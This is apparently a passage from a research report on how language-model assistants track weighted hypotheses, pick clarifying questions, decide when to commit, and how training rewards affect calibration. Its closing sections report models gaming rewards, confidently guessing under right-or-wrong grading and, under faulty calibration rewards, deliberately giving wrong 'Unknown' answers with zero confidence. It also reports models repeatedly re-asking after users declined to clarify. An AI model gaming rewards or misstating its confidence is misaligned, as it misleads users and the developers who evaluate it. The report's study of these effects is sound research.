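Writing down the state of a conversation does not always help a model. Lin and colleagues tried a ledger with room for only one interpretation. Success was 44.6%, about the same as with the plain history, but contamination rose from 0.177 to 0.295. The model has nowhere to record an alternative, so it has to present its guess as the state of the task.

Making room for more hypotheses had mixed results.

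| Hypotheses listed | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 5.0% |

Going from one hypothesis to five helped Pro and hurt Flash. All six scores were far below the 43.2% for plain history in the main comparison, so the format may have interfered with the task. Contamination with several hypotheses averaged 1.029, nearly six times the figure for plain history. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because an answer that lists its rejected hypotheses will contain traces of them. Lin and colleagues conclude that a longer list helps only if the model can also weigh the hypotheses and discard those the evidence contradicts.

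Varshney and Yadav found a similar problem with formatting instructions that users added, changed and withdrew. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write down the current instructions before each reply. Its list was exactly right only 0.3% of the time, and the share of conversations without a mistake fell from 27.5% to 8.8%.

Giving the model an accurate list did not always help either. The model followed 13% of withdrawn instructions with no list, and 15% with a list of only the active instructions. When the list named the withdrawn instructions under a heading telling the model not to follow them, the model followed 38% of them. Mentioning a withdrawn instruction, even to forbid it, apparently made the model more likely to follow it.

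Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep its own list. On familiar types of instruction, the list was exactly right in 92% of turns, but the model followed withdrawn instructions more than twice as often as before training. Tracking changes and acting on them are separate skills. A larger model may do better, and a withdrawn instruction is not quite the same as a contradicted hypothesis. Still, the results suggest keeping contradicted hypotheses in the archive and out of the text the assistant uses to write its final answer.

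### Hidden reasoning

The simplest place to keep the list is in the reasoning, often unseen by users, that a model writes before its reply. This needs no extra software and keeps the reply uncluttered. Reasoning models can now do the arithmetic well, at least when given the probabilities.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify a protein as one of eight fictional types, using up to six experiments. The models were told the starting probability of each type and exactly how the experiments worked. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right answer a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than the one given by a program that followed Bayes' rule. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

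The drawback is extra text, as models often wrote thousands of words or tokens rechecking a result that was already correct. They also failed when the arithmetic became too hard to do in writing. In a version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but invented simulation results or made crude approximations.

Hidden reasoning is also a poor place to keep a list between conversations. When three models judged related events in separate chats, their probabilities contradicted one another more than half the time on almost every check. Within a single chat, the rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues therefore recommend storing the probabilities explicitly, even for models that update them well.

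*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the probabilities models stated during games with estimates that researchers read from the models' internal activity. In early rounds, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, so a list in the hidden reasoning may misrepresent the information the model is using. Updating got worse as the games went on, so a long conversation may cause trouble too.

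### A visible note

A note the user can see is easier to correct. The shop owner might notice that the assistant recorded the wrong release date, or add a cause it missed. The note also carries over from one message to the next, so the assistant does not have to rebuild the list each time.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that works this way. Each time the agent acts, for example by searching, it also rewrites a structured note of its current beliefs. The researchers found that making the model explain each change encouraged more coherent updates. But they stress that this is not technically Bayesian inference, because the model never calculates how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The note constrains the form of an update but does not ensure that the numbers are right.

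The note takes up space and gives the user more to read besides the answer. A note reading "payment provider, 52%" might also anchor the assistant, as Gemma's visible answers did. Listing the evidence beside each weight gives the assistant something to check, but nobody appears to have tested whether this prevents anchoring.

### An external program

A program can store the record and do the arithmetic exactly. It applies the same rule to every hypothesis, gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, and can recalculate everything when a fact turns out to be wrong.

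*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) takes this approach furthest. A program updates the probabilities after each observation, and the language model chooses the next action. The model receives only the updated probabilities, not the log of past actions and observations, so the wording of old messages can't influence its choice. In two test environments, agents with the program earned higher scores and had better calibrated beliefs than agents that described their uncertainty in ordinary language.

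The program needs a complete list of possible states and the probability of every observation in each one. These are available in a designed test environment but not in a conversation with a shop owner. If the true cause is a fraud filter and the program's list omits it, the program will divide the probability among the wrong causes. A model that receives only those probabilities cannot use a clue in the log that points to a cause missing from the list.

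A program can also apply the wrong rule consistently. If the situation may change during the conversation, for instance because the payment provider recovers, the program must adjust the probabilities for that possibility before it considers new evidence. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm accidentally left this step out.

A less rigid arrangement lets the model write the calculation itself. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro access to Python for the protein problem it could not solve by reasoning alone. The model wrote a suitable simulation and matched the Bayesian program. They suggest that modern reasoning models may no longer need strict external control of updating. But the model had a full description of the experiments. In the checkout problem, it would have to estimate that the owner's report is 5% likely under one cause and 50% likely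 under another, and code cannot check those guesses.

Sometimes a program can test a hypothesis directly. In *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026) express each hypothesis as a database query and run it to see whether it returns the observed items. If it does not, the system runs parts of the query separately to find where it goes wrong. The system keeps only the best hypothesis, which works for finding one good explanation but would not show that two explanations fit equally well.

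### Weighted samples

When there are too many possible explanations to list, a system can keep a sample of them. Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, keep a fixed number of hypotheses called particles. After each piece of evidence, the system extends or revises the particles and reweights them. If a few particles have most of the weight, it draws a new sample in which likely hypotheses appear several times and unlikely ones may disappear.

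*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar et al., 2025) uses this approach to work out what characters in a story believe. Its method, thought tracing, has five steps.

1. The model establishes what the character can see at each point and proposes four hypotheses about the character's beliefs.
2. When something happens, it revises each hypothesis to take account of the event.
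3. It rates how likely the character's action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six phrases that range from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The system converts these phrases into weights.
4. If the weights are too uneven, the system draws a new sample. If the hypotheses are too similar, it paraphrases them.
5. At the end, the model summarises the hypotheses at each point, giving more space to those with higher weights.

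On one set of story questions, thought tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0%, compared with 67.0% when the model reasoned step by step. Most of the gain came from parts of the method other than weighting the hypotheses. Giving all hypotheses equal weight lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, while omitting the step about what the character can see lowered it by 16.2 points. On a benchmark of group conversations, equal weights made no difference for GPT-4o. The models are old, but the result is a good reason to test each part of such a system separately.

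Sampling fails when all the hypotheses share a mistake. In stories about someone searching a house, the models often proposed that the person was looking for an object they had repeatedly passed. The person was probably not looking for that object, since they kept searching. Reweighting the hypotheses cannot help if none of them is right, and paraphrasing does not add a new idea.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues rely less on a model's judgement by having it write each hypothesis both in words and as a short program, which they run to check whether the hypothesis fits an example. They also allow a 1% chance that an example is mislabelled, so a single mismatch does not eliminate a hypothesis. On 250 puzzles in which people infer a rule from examples, their system predicted which puzzles people would find hard. With only five proposals at a time, it did better than a specialised system that searched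 up to 500,000 programs. They aimed to imitate human learning, including its errors, so this does not show that the system is the most accurate one. It also cannot propose ideas that the underlying model does not understand, and it relies on the model's judgement when code cannot check whether a hypothesis fits.

A small sample can lose the right answer by chance. If a system draws four new particles, a hypothesis with a weight of 10% has a 66% chance of disappearing (0.9⁴). With 20 particles the chance is 12%, and with 70 it is below 0.1%. This may partly explain why Piriyakulkij and colleagues saw stronger anchoring when they cut their system from 70 particles to 20.

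In the checkout problem, the release had a weight of only .10 shortly before the logs showed that it was probably to blame. A system with four particles would more likely than not have discarded it. When there are only a few named causes, the assistant doesn't need to sample. It can store the whole list outside the conversation and update it with a few lines of code. Sampling becomes worthwhile when there are too many possibilities to write down, but the assistant then needs to propose new ones regularly to replace those lost by chance.

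## Choose the next question and decide when to commit

Once an assistant has a weighted list of hypotheses, it must decide whether to ask another question, run a check or act. Almost any question might reduce its uncertainty a little, so the assistant needs a way to compare questions with one another and with acting now.

### Two ways to rank questions

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

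- Entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*, added up over all the hypotheses
- Expected information gain = entropy now − Σ P(answer) × entropy after that answer

The assistant doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages a question's gain over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a shopping assistant that works this way. Each hypothesis is a product the customer might want, and the assistant asks the question with the highest expected gain. It was more likely to find the preferred product than models simply prompted to ask questions.

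Value of information measures how much an answer should improve the decision. The idea comes from 1960s decision theory, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents.

- Value of acting now = the highest Σ P(hypothesis) × utility(action, hypothesis) that any action offers
- Value of information = Σ P(answer) × value of acting after that answer − value of acting now

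Utility is a number for how good the result is, such as money earned or minutes saved.

### The value of one check

In the checkout problem, the owner's report that the failures began before the release left the payment provider as the leading hypothesis. Suppose the assistant then has to choose a fix before anyone has looked at the logs. Each named cause needs a different fix, so switching to a backup provider has a 52% chance of being right.

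The assistant could first check whether the provider reports an incident. The probability of "yes" is .80 if the provider is at fault and .05 otherwise. Multiplying each weight by these probabilities gives the last two columns.

| | Weight | And the answer is "yes" | And the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent release | .10 | .005 | .095 |
| Payment provider | .52 | .416 | .104 |
| Database | .25 | .013 | .238 |
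| Something else | .13 | .007 | .124 |
| Total | 1.00 | .44 | .56 |

The assistant should switch providers if the answer is "yes" and repair the database, now the most likely cause, if it is "no". It will then be right in about 65% of cases (.416 + .238), up from 52%. If a wrong fix wastes 240 minutes, this 13-point improvement saves about 32 minutes on average, or about 22 after subtracting the ten minutes the check takes.

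Cheaper mistakes or slower checks reverse the decision.

| Cost of a wrong fix | Time the check takes | Value of the answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 minutes | 10 minutes | 32 minutes | Check |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | Act now |
| 240 minutes | 45 minutes | 32 minutes | Act now |

### Uncertainty that does not affect the decision

The two measures disagree when an answer would settle something that doesn't affect what the assistant does. Suppose the provider has two data centres, equally likely to fail, and the shop's payments go through only one of them. If the provider is at fault, asking which centre the shop uses will reveal which one has failed. The expected information gain is .52 bits, slightly more than the .48 bits from asking about an incident. But the question is worth nothing, because the fix is to switch providers whichever centre has failed, and the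 answer doesn't change how likely the provider is to be at fault.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of planning tasks. A sweet manufacturer wants the most profitable blend of ingredients, but the agent's price list is out of date. With the old price of glucose syrup, the agent would calculate the best possible profit as $3,250 instead of $2,800. Correcting that price doesn't change the best blend, so an agent that knows the other facts gains nothing by asking about it. Correcting the price of maltose does change the best blend, so that price is worth asking about.

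Information gain is still useful when the assistant can't estimate how bad each mistake would be. It works best when every hypothesis requires a different action and all mistakes are about equally bad, as with the shopping assistant.

### When to commit

The assistant should commit when no available question would reduce its expected loss. Let *p* be the chance that the best action now is right, *p′* the expected chance after asking, *L* the loss from a mistake and *c* the loss from asking. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L* for acting now and *c* + (1 − *p′*) × *L* for asking first, so asking is better only if (*p′* − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*.

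A quick test is to compare the time a check would take with (1 − *p*) × *L*, the most that even a perfect answer could save. If the provider reports an incident, the probability that it is at fault rises to about 95%, and a perfect answer could save only 13 minutes. Another ten-minute check would have to remove more than three quarters of the remaining risk to be worthwhile, so the assistant should normally switch providers. If there is no incident, the database is the leading hypothesis at only 42%, and a perfect answer could save 138 minutes. The assistant should probably keep looking, especially as "something else" has risen to 22%.

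A fixed rule such as "act at 90% confidence" doesn't account for the stakes or the questions the assistant could ask. An assistant that is 60% sure should still commit if nothing it can find out would change its choice.

An assistant that follows this rule looks only one question ahead, so it can miss facts that matter only in combination. In one of the tasks by Tang and colleagues, an agent plans shared rides without knowing that no passenger may travel for more than 25 minutes. Learning this limit changes the best plan only if the agent also knows the other missing facts, so an agent that values questions one at a time might never ask about it. For an important decision, the assistant should therefore also consider pairs of questions before it commits.

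A simpler rule applies when each check conclusively confirms or rules out one cause and the assistant must continue until it finds the right one. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) shows that the assistant should then rank causes by their probability divided by the time the check takes, and check the highest first. Suppose checking the provider takes 40 minutes on the phone and testing the database takes five. If the assistant stops once it finds the cause, starting with the database takes an average of 5 + .75 × 40 = 35 minutes for these two checks. Starting with the provider takes 40 + .48 × 5, or about 42 minutes, even though the provider is twice as likely to be at fault.

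### Reversible, urgent and safe actions

If an action is easy to undo, a mistake does little harm, so few questions are worth asking first. The action may also serve as a test. If reversing the release takes two minutes and the owner can see at once whether the checkout recovers, trying it may be quicker than investigating. This works only if the step can be undone, which is true of drafting an email but not of sending it.

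Urgency favours acting immediately when the harm from waiting grows faster than the harm from a mistake, or when there is a deadline. If a sale ends in 15 minutes, for example, a ten-minute check may leave no time for any fix. But if the shop loses the same amount for every minute the checkout is down, raising that amount makes the check and a wrong fix more expensive in the same proportion, so the decision doesn't change. The assistant can also act and ask at the same time, for example by switching providers while the owner looks for an incident report.

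Some actions suit every open hypothesis. Pausing advertisements that send customers to a broken checkout makes sense whatever the cause, so the assistant can recommend it before asking anything. If a single action is best under every hypothesis, asking a question can't improve the choice.

A safe action may also be second best under each hypothesis but better than gambling on one. Suppose the shop can take orders by invoice, with a loss equivalent to 60 minutes whatever the cause. Switching providers immediately has an expected loss of 115 minutes, so invoicing is better. The safe option also makes the incident check less valuable, because after a "no" the assistant can use invoices instead of gambling on the database. The check is now worth about 21 minutes instead of 32, which is still more than the ten minutes it takes.

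### Can models estimate the value of a question?

The arithmetic is easy, but the assistant has to estimate the probabilities. In the method used by Dong and colleagues, a language model assigns a probability to each hypothesis, predicts how the user might answer each question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, or commits if none is worth asking. Dong and colleagues tested the method with two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping.

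Their most detailed comparison used Gemini on a mix of animal-guessing and diagnosis tasks, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. They compared the method with asking a fixed number of questions, asking until confidence reached a threshold, and not asking at all, with the best settings chosen for each level of cost.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | Which alternative |
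|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Ask five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Ask until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never ask |

The best alternative changed with the cost, which supports the case against fixed thresholds. But the value-based method lost at the two highest costs, and at the highest it did worse than an agent that never asked. Accurate estimates should prevent this on average, so the model probably overestimated what its questions would achieve. It may have become too confident after imagined answers. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnosis than for animals. They supplied the questions in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a model can think of good ones.

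Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, calculate probabilities from the values that the agent's software permits. A flight-booking tool, for example, requires certain details, each of which may have a short list of permitted values. Suppose the user hasn't said which of three cabin classes or which of two payment cards to use. If the six possible bookings are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/6. Learning the cabin class would raise the chance of making the right booking to 1/2, while learning the card would raise it only to 1/3, so the agent asks about the cabin first.

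This is the same calculation as in the checkout example, but without a penalty for mistakes. One weakness is that it treats the options as equally likely. If 90% of users fly economy, the agent has a 45% chance of making the right booking without asking anything. Asking about the cabin adds only 5 percentage points and asking about the card adds 45, so the ranking of the two questions reverses. The formula also treats every wrong action as equally bad, whether it deletes a file or chooses the wrong font.

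Their agent lowers a question's score for each time it has already asked about the same detail. It commits when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the probability of the leading action. With GPT-4o, it asked 1.39 questions per ambiguous task and made 59.7% of the required tool calls correctly. The most accurate alternative asked 2.56 questions and got 55.7% right. In a smaller test, the penalty reduced questions by 18% to 27% with little effect on accuracy. But the agent asked roughly one question per task even when the request had left nothing out.

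### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Medical diagnosis is a good setting for testing these ideas because asking questions and ordering tests both cost money. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult published cases into a benchmark, SDBench. A doctor or model starts with a few sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model has the case file and reveals only what is requested. Each visit costs $300, however many questions it includes, and test prices come mainly from a US health system's price list.

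Their system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles.

- The first keeps the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates them after each finding.
- The second chooses up to three tests that best distinguish the leading diagnoses.
- The third challenges the leading diagnosis, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- The fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
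- The fifth checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel asks a question, runs a test or commits. It considers cost when choosing tests, but it commits when its certainty passes a threshold, so it doesn't fully apply the stopping rule above.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors, on the 56 newest cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |
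| OpenAI's o3 with a plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The plain model fixated on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

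With o3, the panel's main benefit was lower cost, since the 3-point gain in accuracy without a budget was not statistically significant. The plain prompt did not mention cost, so some of the saving may have come from telling the model that tests are expensive. The comparison with doctors is weak because they were generalists who could not look anything up or consult a specialist. None of the patients was healthy, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. The benchmark also leaves out the risk and delay of tests, which matter in urgent cases.

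Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the system solved 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for general practitioners, but that its benefits were limited in emergencies. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 80% on a separate set of emergency cases and says a hospital study is planned. The simulation did not measure whether patients would do better with the system.

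Other researchers have found the panel expensive. *GraphDx* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran the panel with DeepSeek-V3 on real hospital records and found that it cost $1,497 per case, compared with $340 for GraphDx. The panel also did badly with a smaller model. *CDPR* (2026) found that panels tend to request extra confirmatory tests each time they review a case, and that training a single model to choose tests worked better. A role that challenges the leading diagnosis should therefore be limited, like any other source of questions, to those whose answers are worth their cost.

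### Asking too much

Models also misjudge when to stop asking. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests and paired each with six types of simulated user, producing 6,120 conversations. After the assistant's first clarifying question, the user gave a precise answer, refused to clarify, or gave a vague, irrelevant, contradictory or factually wrong reply. The model then had to answer the request or ask again. Luo and colleagues counted answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking again as correct after the other four.

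| Correct decisions after the user | Gave a precise reply | Gave a vague reply | Refused to clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as conversations go on. This fits small models such as Qwen, whose accuracy fell from 87% on the first turn to 21% on the third. But Claude and Gemini more often asked another question when they should have answered. Gemini asked again in about 85% of cases after the user had refused to clarify. A program that always asked again would score 67% across the six types of user, while the ten models averaged between 58% and 77%.

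Some of the extra questions may have been reasonable. The correct decision depended on the type of user, and nobody had listed the details each request needed, so a precise reply to one question could have left another unanswered.

Luo and colleagues propose that an assistant stop asking questions once it has every required detail and none of them conflict. This rule fails when the user refuses to clarify, because the assistant never gets the missing detail. Value of information works better for refusals because it includes the chance of getting a useful answer. If the owner has already declined to look for an incident report and has only a 20% chance of agreeing now, asking again is worth about six minutes instead of 32.

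Luo and colleagues' system, ClarifyAgent, predicts the user's type before deciding whether to ask a question. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of correct decisions after refusals from 44% to 82% and overall accuracy from 71% to 88%. However, the system chose from the same six types that they had used to build the benchmark, and real users may not fit those types as neatly.

An assistant can ask many questions and still miss the important facts. Tang and colleagues gave agents 43 planning tasks with some facts missing, and a simulated person who could supply them. Many of the facts that changed the best plan were paired with a similar fact that had no effect on it. For example, one vehicle's early return time might matter while another's made no difference. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the similar but unimportant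 ones. On one set of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the important facts.

The rules made these tasks harder than many real conversations. The simulated person answered only questions about specific objects, so "Are there any other constraints?" revealed nothing. A real dispatcher might answer that question with several important facts, so an assistant should often ask it first.

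Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the person with the missing facts, in 79 sessions. Their replies were short and usually gave only one or two facts. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without supplying the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. An assistant that acts first and relies on the user to correct it may therefore learn only that something is wrong.

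There is less evidence about how users feel about being questioned. Dong and colleagues warn that frequent questions can frustrate users and erode trust, but they measured neither effect. They applied the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that modelling the real burden is an open problem. A fifth question may annoy a user more than the first, and looking up a server log takes more effort than choosing between two options. A developer could start by roughly estimating the time each answer takes, then raise the estimate if users often ignore questions or abandon conversations after them.

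## Reward an honest list of hypotheses

The assistant uses the weights in its differential list to choose a question and to decide when to commit. If it gives one hypothesis too much weight, it stops asking too soon. But developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the weights.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

In the memo example, the assistant gave a 40% chance that tomorrow's "review" was a board meeting. Under the usual reward, drafting the memo for the board earns 0.4 on average. Asking which meeting the user means earns 0, because the grader finds no correct answer in the reply, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would earn more.

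Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models confidently state falsehoods partly because training and tests both reward guessing. Their later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proves that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

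Developers use such benchmarks to choose between models, so the scoring affects training even when it isn't the training reward. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses *L*, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and a guess with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

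They tested this on 4,326 questions with four models from 2025. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

| | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, one answer | Score with a stated penalty of 1, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .71 | .61 | .46 | .55 |
| GPT-5 | .49 | .42 | .18 | .30 |
| Grok 4 | .49 | .36 | .22 | .26 |
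| Claude Opus 4.5 | .37 | .34 | .14 | .17 |

The check reduced errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When errors were penalized, the check raised every score. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

This experiment changed the tests, not the training. Users also rarely say how sure they need an answer to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that reports the weight it gives each hypothesis avoids this problem, because users can apply their own thresholds.

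### How training narrows the answers

The usual reward also discourages a model from considering alternatives. In a common form of reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers each question several times. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model sees many faults that it can't tell apart. Cause A is responsible for 70% of them, B for 20% and C for 10%. If the model names the causes in those proportions, it is right 54% of the time (.7² + .2² + .1²). Answering A is right 70% of the time, which is above that average, and answering B or C is right only 20% or 10% of the time. Training therefore shifts probability towards A until the model never mentions B or C.

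Researchers measure this loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. In the example, training raises pass@1 from 54% to 70%. But pass@3 falls from 81% to 70%, because all three attempts now produce the same answer.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and Choi, that found this pattern in real models. It also measures variety on DDXPlus, a medical dataset. Thirty answers from a model trained to give one diagnosis contained about four distinct diagnoses on average, compared with about eight in thirty answers from a model trained to list three at a time. Part of that gap comes from the reward rule, because the second model earned nothing if it repeated a diagnosis within a list. The comparison also leaves out the model before training, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed.

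A fall in pass@k after training is open to interpretation. Training may have removed solutions the model once had, or it may have left them intact and only made the model less likely to produce them. A high pass@k before training may also have overstated the model's ability, because a model that guesses widely will sometimes be right by luck when it gets many attempts.

Other results from Puri and colleagues support this last possibility, at least in medicine. When they asked the model trained on single answers for three diagnoses at once, 99% of its answers were distinct, and 67% were correct. The untrained model got 31% right on the same request. The trained model could still produce alternatives, but it rarely did when asked for one answer.

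Puri and colleagues cite methods by Chen and colleagues and by Walder and Karkhanis that train on pass@k directly, rewarding each response for its contribution to the success of the whole set. In the example, a model that answers A, B and C once each would always include the right cause. But the assistant would have to run several times to produce a list, and the list would have no weights.

### A penalty for overconfidence and hedging

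The quadratic rule, or Brier score, can score a whole list of hypotheses, and because it is a proper scoring rule, it rewards honest weights. It compares the model's reported weights *r* with the outcome *x*, which is 1 for the hypothesis that turns out to be true and 0 for the rest.

- Penalty = Σ (*r* − *x*)²

If the model believes that a hypothesis has probability *p*, it expects to pay (1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and *r*² with probability 1 − *p*. This comes to *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*, which is the same as (*r* − *p*)² + *p* − *p*². The probabilities add up to 1, so the total over the list is:

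- Expected penalty = (1 − Σ *p*²) + Σ (*r* − *p*)²

The first part depends only on the model's beliefs, and it shrinks as evidence favours one hypothesis. The second part penalises misreporting. It is zero when every weight matches the model's belief, and it grows equally whether a weight is too high or too low.

For beliefs of .7, .2 and .1, the penalties are as follows.

| Report | If A is true | If B is true | If C is true | Expected penalty |
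|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (.7, .2, .1) | .14 | 1.14 | 1.34 | .46 |
| Full commitment (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | .60 |
| Even split (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | .67 | .67 | .67 | .67 |

Committing fully to A gives the best result when A is true, but the large penalty on the occasions when A is false outweighs the gain. An even split is never very wrong, but it has the highest average penalty because it discards information the model has. The same rule therefore discourages both early commitment and hedging.

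### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied this idea to single answers. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state an answer and its confidence *q*. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

- Reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average from the first term. If the assistant honestly reports *p* as its confidence, the answer loses an average of *p*(1 − *p*) from the second term, so its expected reward is *p*². The 40% guess about the memo has an expected reward of .16 if the assistant reports 40% confidence, and −.20 if it claims to be certain. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the assistant still does best by giving its most probable answer.

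The RLCR reward is closely related to the threshold tests of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0, and abstaining earns a credit *t*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A model that answers whenever its confidence is above *t* scores on average ½ plus half the RLCR reward. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for users with any tolerance for error.

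Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions, sometimes removing the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table compares RLCR with the right-or-wrong reward on accuracy and expected calibration error.

| | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 37 points | 3 points |
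| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 46 points | 21 points |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 37 points to 34. The RLCR model had an error of 9 points even without that analysis.

An error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. On those questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. RLCR scores one answer at a time, so it never compares the model's confidence in one answer with its confidence in competing answers.

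### When calibration training teaches wrong answers

The balance between the two terms matters because a model rewarded only on squared error could avoid every penalty by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. An honest guess with 40% confidence would receive an average penalty of .24, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a model can do better on hard questions by being wrong on purpose, even when correct answers earn a reward. If the squared error counts double, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 50%. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is negative below about 65%.

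They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards. These are its accuracies on questions with some of the source material removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

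By the end, models trained with the faulty rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Doubling the squared error hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

A reward with a sound formula can still train a model poorly. One reward that Tan and colleagues had proved safe from this kind of gaming lowered accuracy on easy problems in the second mathematics set from 53% to 33%, while the plain squared error gave 51%. They also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. A developer could use the kind that penalizes overconfidence more where mistakes are especially harmful.

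### Training on the whole list

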